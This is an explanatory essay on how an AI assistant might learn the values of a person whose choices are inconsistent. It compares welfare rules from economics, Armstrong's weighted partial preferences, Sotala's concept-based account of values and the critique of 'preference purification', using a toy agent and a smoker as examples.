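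The statistician Leonard Savage applied this kind of correction to himself. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes his response to the Allais paradox. He first preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $500,000, a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Together these preferences broke his own rules of rational choice. He then rewrote all four gambles as prizes for lottery tickets numbered 1 to 100. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble he took, so he concluded that only the first 11 tickets should matter. The prizes for those tickets were the same in both pairs. He still felt drawn to his original answers, but he sided with the rules.

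Higher-order preferences can conflict too. In a well-known joke, a customer orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Most people would prefer not to choose like that. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy also lets an option he doesn't take affect his choice, and he would defend doing so. He needs a third-order preference to make an exception to the second-order one.

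A post on the AI Alignment Forum proposed a learner that starts with the reward function that fits a person's behaviour and subtracts whatever she would call a bias at some level. Higher levels always take precedence in this proposal, an assumption acknowledged in the post as one that may be too simple. For instance, someone might want to stop procrastinating, but not if it made her less imaginative.

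It is hard to say why a preference should have more authority just because it is about another preference. Suppose a man's parents taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to men, and he wishes he didn't feel it. An assistant that always put higher-order preferences first would help him suppress the attraction, even though the wish may be what harms him. Other people's approval can also shape such wishes especially easily, as with the smoker who tells a friend that she wants to quit. And this approach can't determine what the toy agent should have for lunch, because that agent has no higher-order preferences.

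### Judging welfare by choices alone

Economists usually judge whether a change makes someone better off by what she would choose, so inconsistent choices are a problem for them as well. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that needs no theory of her motives. They separate the options on a menu from "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day or a number she has just heard, which may affect her choice but which the economist treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Write C(M, d) for the options she is willing to choose from menu M under condition d. Then x is better than y if

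$$y \notin C(M,d) \quad \text{for every condition } d \text{ and every menu } M \text{ that contains both } x \text{ and } y$$

Bernheim and Rangel rank x above y if a person never chooses y when she could have x. They prove that this relation never forms a cycle, and that any other rule that never overrules a person's choice ranks fewer pairs.

Suppose a student would pay up to $9 for a bottle of wine after thinking about a low number and up to $28 after a high one. The rule implies that he is better off buying the wine at $5 and worse off buying it at $40. For prices between $9 and $28, it doesn't settle whether buying makes him better off, and Bernheim and Rangel advise the economist "to live with whatever ambiguity remains". This seems right, since his choices don't show which number led him to the correct price.

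But the toy agent's choices defeat the rule. Because the agent deadlocks over the full menu and picks Y a quarter of the time, the rule can't rank X above Y even though all three orderings do. The same deadlock prevents the rule from ranking any other pair. (Green and Hojman's approach, which looks for unanimity among the underlying preferences, would rank X above Y if it had the right orderings.)

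Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to exclude choices that are a poor guide to welfare, so we might discard every menu on which the agent deadlocks, namely the full menu and the two menus of three that contain both W and Z. The rule then ranks X above Y, Y above W, W above Z and Z above X, so every lunch is worse than some other. The proof that the rule produces no cycles requires data from every menu, so it does not apply here. Bernheim and Rangel also define a weaker relation, on which x is better than y if the agent is sometimes willing to choose x but not y, and never the reverse. With all the menus included, that relation produces the same cycle, again with X above Y.

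Excluding choices also requires a judgement about which ones are mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel discuss someone who prefers one option a day ahead and the other when the time comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation hadn't yet affected it, while others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices can't settle this, and their framework lets an economist count both. If both count, it would give no recommendation for the smoker, who refuses cigarettes in the morning and buys them in the evening.

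Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Choice and individual welfare*, want a rule that always gives a ranking. They begin with a friend who chooses x when the options are x and y, but y when z is available as well. If you were buying the friend a present, you might favour y because it won against more rivals, or x because it won the direct comparison. Their rule gives each option a score. In one simple version, the score is

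$$U(x) = \sum_{M \ni x} w(|M|)\, p(x \mid M)$$

where p(x | M) is how often the person chooses x from menu M, and w is a weight that depends only on the number of options. If larger menus get more weight, the friend receives y, and if pairs get the most weight, the friend receives x. The main assumption behind the rule is that if two sets of data each favour x over y, the combined data should too. When someone's choices are consistent, this version of the rule simply returns her own ranking.

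For the toy agent, the method correctly ranks X above Y. But it puts Z first, whatever positive weights the economist uses, while the points in the earlier table put X first. X and Z tie on the pairs, where each wins two of three, and on the full menu, where the agent picks each a quarter of the time. Z comes out ahead because its choice frequencies in the three-option menus add up to 5/3, compared with 4/3 for X.

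Chambers and Hayashi acknowledge that the weights come from the economist's prior view, not from the data, and that the rule will count an addict as better off with the drug if he keeps choosing it. The smoker's five packets would therefore be five points in favour of smoking. A score based on frequencies also misses learning, since someone who chose x five times and then y five times may have discovered that she likes y better.

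### Adding up weighted judgements

Armstrong's approach keeps all the parts and gives each a weight. He starts from partial preferences, his term for judgements, made within whatever mental model the person is using, that one kind of situation is better than another. People have very few of these in mind at any moment, so the AI system has to estimate what a person would think if the question came up.

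*One-step hypothetical preferences* limits this to brief prompts, such as a friend's question or an email, and to the first such prompt in a period of perhaps a week. The person would only have to think about the prompt, not answer it, and the system would usually predict her reaction without prompting her. These limits are meant to stop the system from reshaping her values while measuring them. The prompt can still raise a question that is new to her, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights.

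Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* (2019) works through how such judgements might combine into one utility function. A robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt into bins. It prefers each object to be in the correct bin and, for objects on the belt, counts each step towards the exit as bad. But it has no preference comparing a blue egg on the belt with a blue egg anywhere else, so the method gives these two categories the same average value.

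Suppose the belt has four squares, each step to the right loses 1 unit of value, and an egg on the floor is worth 0. The squares are then worth 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, so the robot would gain by moving an egg from the floor to the start of the belt. The common-sense values would be 0, −1, −2 and −3.

Armstrong agrees that such values are odd. In his example, the robot also has a meta-preference, his term for a higher-order preference, that only preferences about the bins should matter. In his method, meta-preferences change the weights of other preferences. This one is strong enough to reduce the weights of both belt preferences to zero, which removes the odd values.

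The approach can give an answer about any situation, takes account of what a person thinks of her own motives without always deferring to it, and lets other researchers check each step. But much of the answer comes from the weights and from default choices such as the equal averages. The robot lost its odd values only because it happened to have a meta-preference that removed them.

Armstrong himself says the weight of a preference is hard to define, and he expects a person's reactions to contradict each other depending on how and when the question is asked. One reader doubted that human minds contain preferences at all, and thought the word might only describe patterns in behaviour. If that is right, it is unclear what the weights would measure.

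### Values as concepts with feelings attached

Sotala tries to define values before combining them. He suggests that values are concepts that group situations in which a person has been rewarded, so that she comes to value those situations for their own sake. The good or bad feeling that a concept evokes would reflect at least part of its value. A learner would first identify what rewards a particular person, including food, emotions and moral intuitions. It would then map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use these to rank outcomes.

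This definition's main strength is that it could help a learner deal with new circumstances. American law traditionally gave landowners unlimited ownership of the space above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the change. Sotala suggests that the new rule was acceptable because it took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A learner might have found this compromise if it had learned why people valued owning land, but not if it had learned only that they preferred unlimited ownership.

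Sotala accepts that a person's values may not yield a consistent ranking. He proposes that the learner predict how the person would resolve a conflict between those values after thinking it over. He relies on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account, in which someone torn about abortion considers the fetus, then the woman, and goes back and forth until one side feels right. The losing intuition may then carry less weight in the next dilemma, so the person's final values could depend on the order of the dilemmas.

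Sotala suggests that if several sets of values are possible, the system could nudge her towards the one that is easiest to satisfy, provided that she approves of the nudging by her current values. This condition would forbid rewriting her mind against her will, but it looks weaker against a long series of small changes, because she would judge each change only by the values that the previous one gave her. The toy agent likewise approved every swap on the way from X to Y. Sotala also acknowledges that his framework doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. It can represent the smoker's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a smoker, but it can't yet explain her lapses.

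### Is there a rational agent inside?

Several of these proposals assume that removing a person's mistakes would leave a consistent set of preferences. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, and argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

In an experiment on coffee mugs, students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had one and were deciding whether to sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. The wording of the offer is clearly not a good reason for the difference, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

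Their main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is like Joe but has perfect attention, information, reasoning and self-control. He knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. Infante and colleagues argue that he still may not be able to work out which is better overall, because no known principle of reasoning guarantees an answer. If there is no answer, he makes no mistake by taking whichever is at the front. He could invent a fixed preference, but the cafeteria manager would learn very little about Joe from it.

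They make a similar point about dual-process theories, which divide the mind into a fast automatic system and a slow reflective one. The reflective system evolved later and seems mainly to help when the automatic one runs into difficulty, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences by itself. To the extent that this division matches the one between model-free and model-based systems, this also counts against trusting only the model-based system.

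The philosopher Daniel Hausman offers one of the more careful defences of purification. He defines a preference as a judgement that takes account of everything the person considers relevant to how much she values each option. Such a judgement can rest on bad reasoning, so it makes sense to call some preferences mistaken. But as Infante and colleagues point out, Hausman accepts that sound reasoning need not rank every pair of options. In a later reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

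Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful, and it seems to defeat the assumption that a hidden consistent ranking must exist. It still leaves room for correcting some mistakes. Infante and colleagues agree that customers who pay more than they need to for identical electricity are probably making a mistake, because it is an objective fact which tariff is cheapest.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification doesn't need an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. That avoids the implausible psychology. But an inconsistent set of attitudes can often be made consistent in several ways, and coherence alone doesn't favour any of them. The toy agent, for example, could become consistent by following any one of its three orderings.

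### What evidence could settle

Better psychology would resolve some of these disagreements, but others are about what ought to count, and would remain even if researchers agreed on every fact about how people choose.

| Proposal | A question for experiments | A question about what ought to count |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the model-based system | Which systems do love and friendship depend on? | Do impulses that serve no plan belong among a person's values? |
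| Follow higher-order preferences | Do they stay the same from one year to the next? | Why should they overrule the others? |
| Bernheim and Rangel's rule | When are people too confused to choose well? | Should an evening choice count as much as a morning one? |
| Armstrong's weighted preferences | How much do answers vary with the wording? | Should a strong feeling count for more than a mild, settled opinion? |
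| Sotala's definition | How do feelings become attached to concepts? | Does enjoyment matter more than craving? |

SuperReasoner raises both kinds of question. Researchers could test whether the position of the cake matters less to people who are rested, attentive and well informed. If the effect disappeared, that would be some evidence of an underlying stable preference. If the effect persisted, the manager would still need a reason to put one dish at the front.

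### Leaving the conflict alone

An assistant could act only where the parts agree and otherwise leave things as they are. For the toy agent, it would replace a cold lunch with a hot one and make no other changes. Nothing it did would make the agent worse off on any ordering.

However, it would rarely do anything. The three orderings agree on only one of the six pairs. If a person's motives gave independent, random rankings of the options, three rankings would agree on a quarter of all pairs on average, and ten would agree on one pair in 512. Real motives overlap more than that, but one opposing motive is still enough to block a change that would help a great deal.

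Sometimes there is also no neutral option. The cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter, and whatever she puts there will sell better. If an assistant says nothing to the smoker on her way home, she will probably buy cigarettes, so its silence favours the craving.

The assistant could ask the person instead. That takes up their time, so it makes little sense for a choice between two similar lunches, and it isn't always possible. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. One group of economists proposes estimating how much the patient overweights losses and distorts probabilities, and then removing both effects from the answers. This gives the doctor a definite recommendation, but it assumes that the patient's extra dislike of losses is a mistake.

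Even when the person can answer, her answer may depend on when she is asked. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. So an assistant that asks the smoker about the next day's route home may get a different answer at breakfast than at six in the evening.

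The assistant could ask her at both times and, if the answers differ, ask which one she wants it to follow. Her reply may also depend on when it asks. Until she settles on an answer, it can stick to help she is free to ignore, such as suggesting the longer walk home, and avoid steps she couldn't easily reverse.
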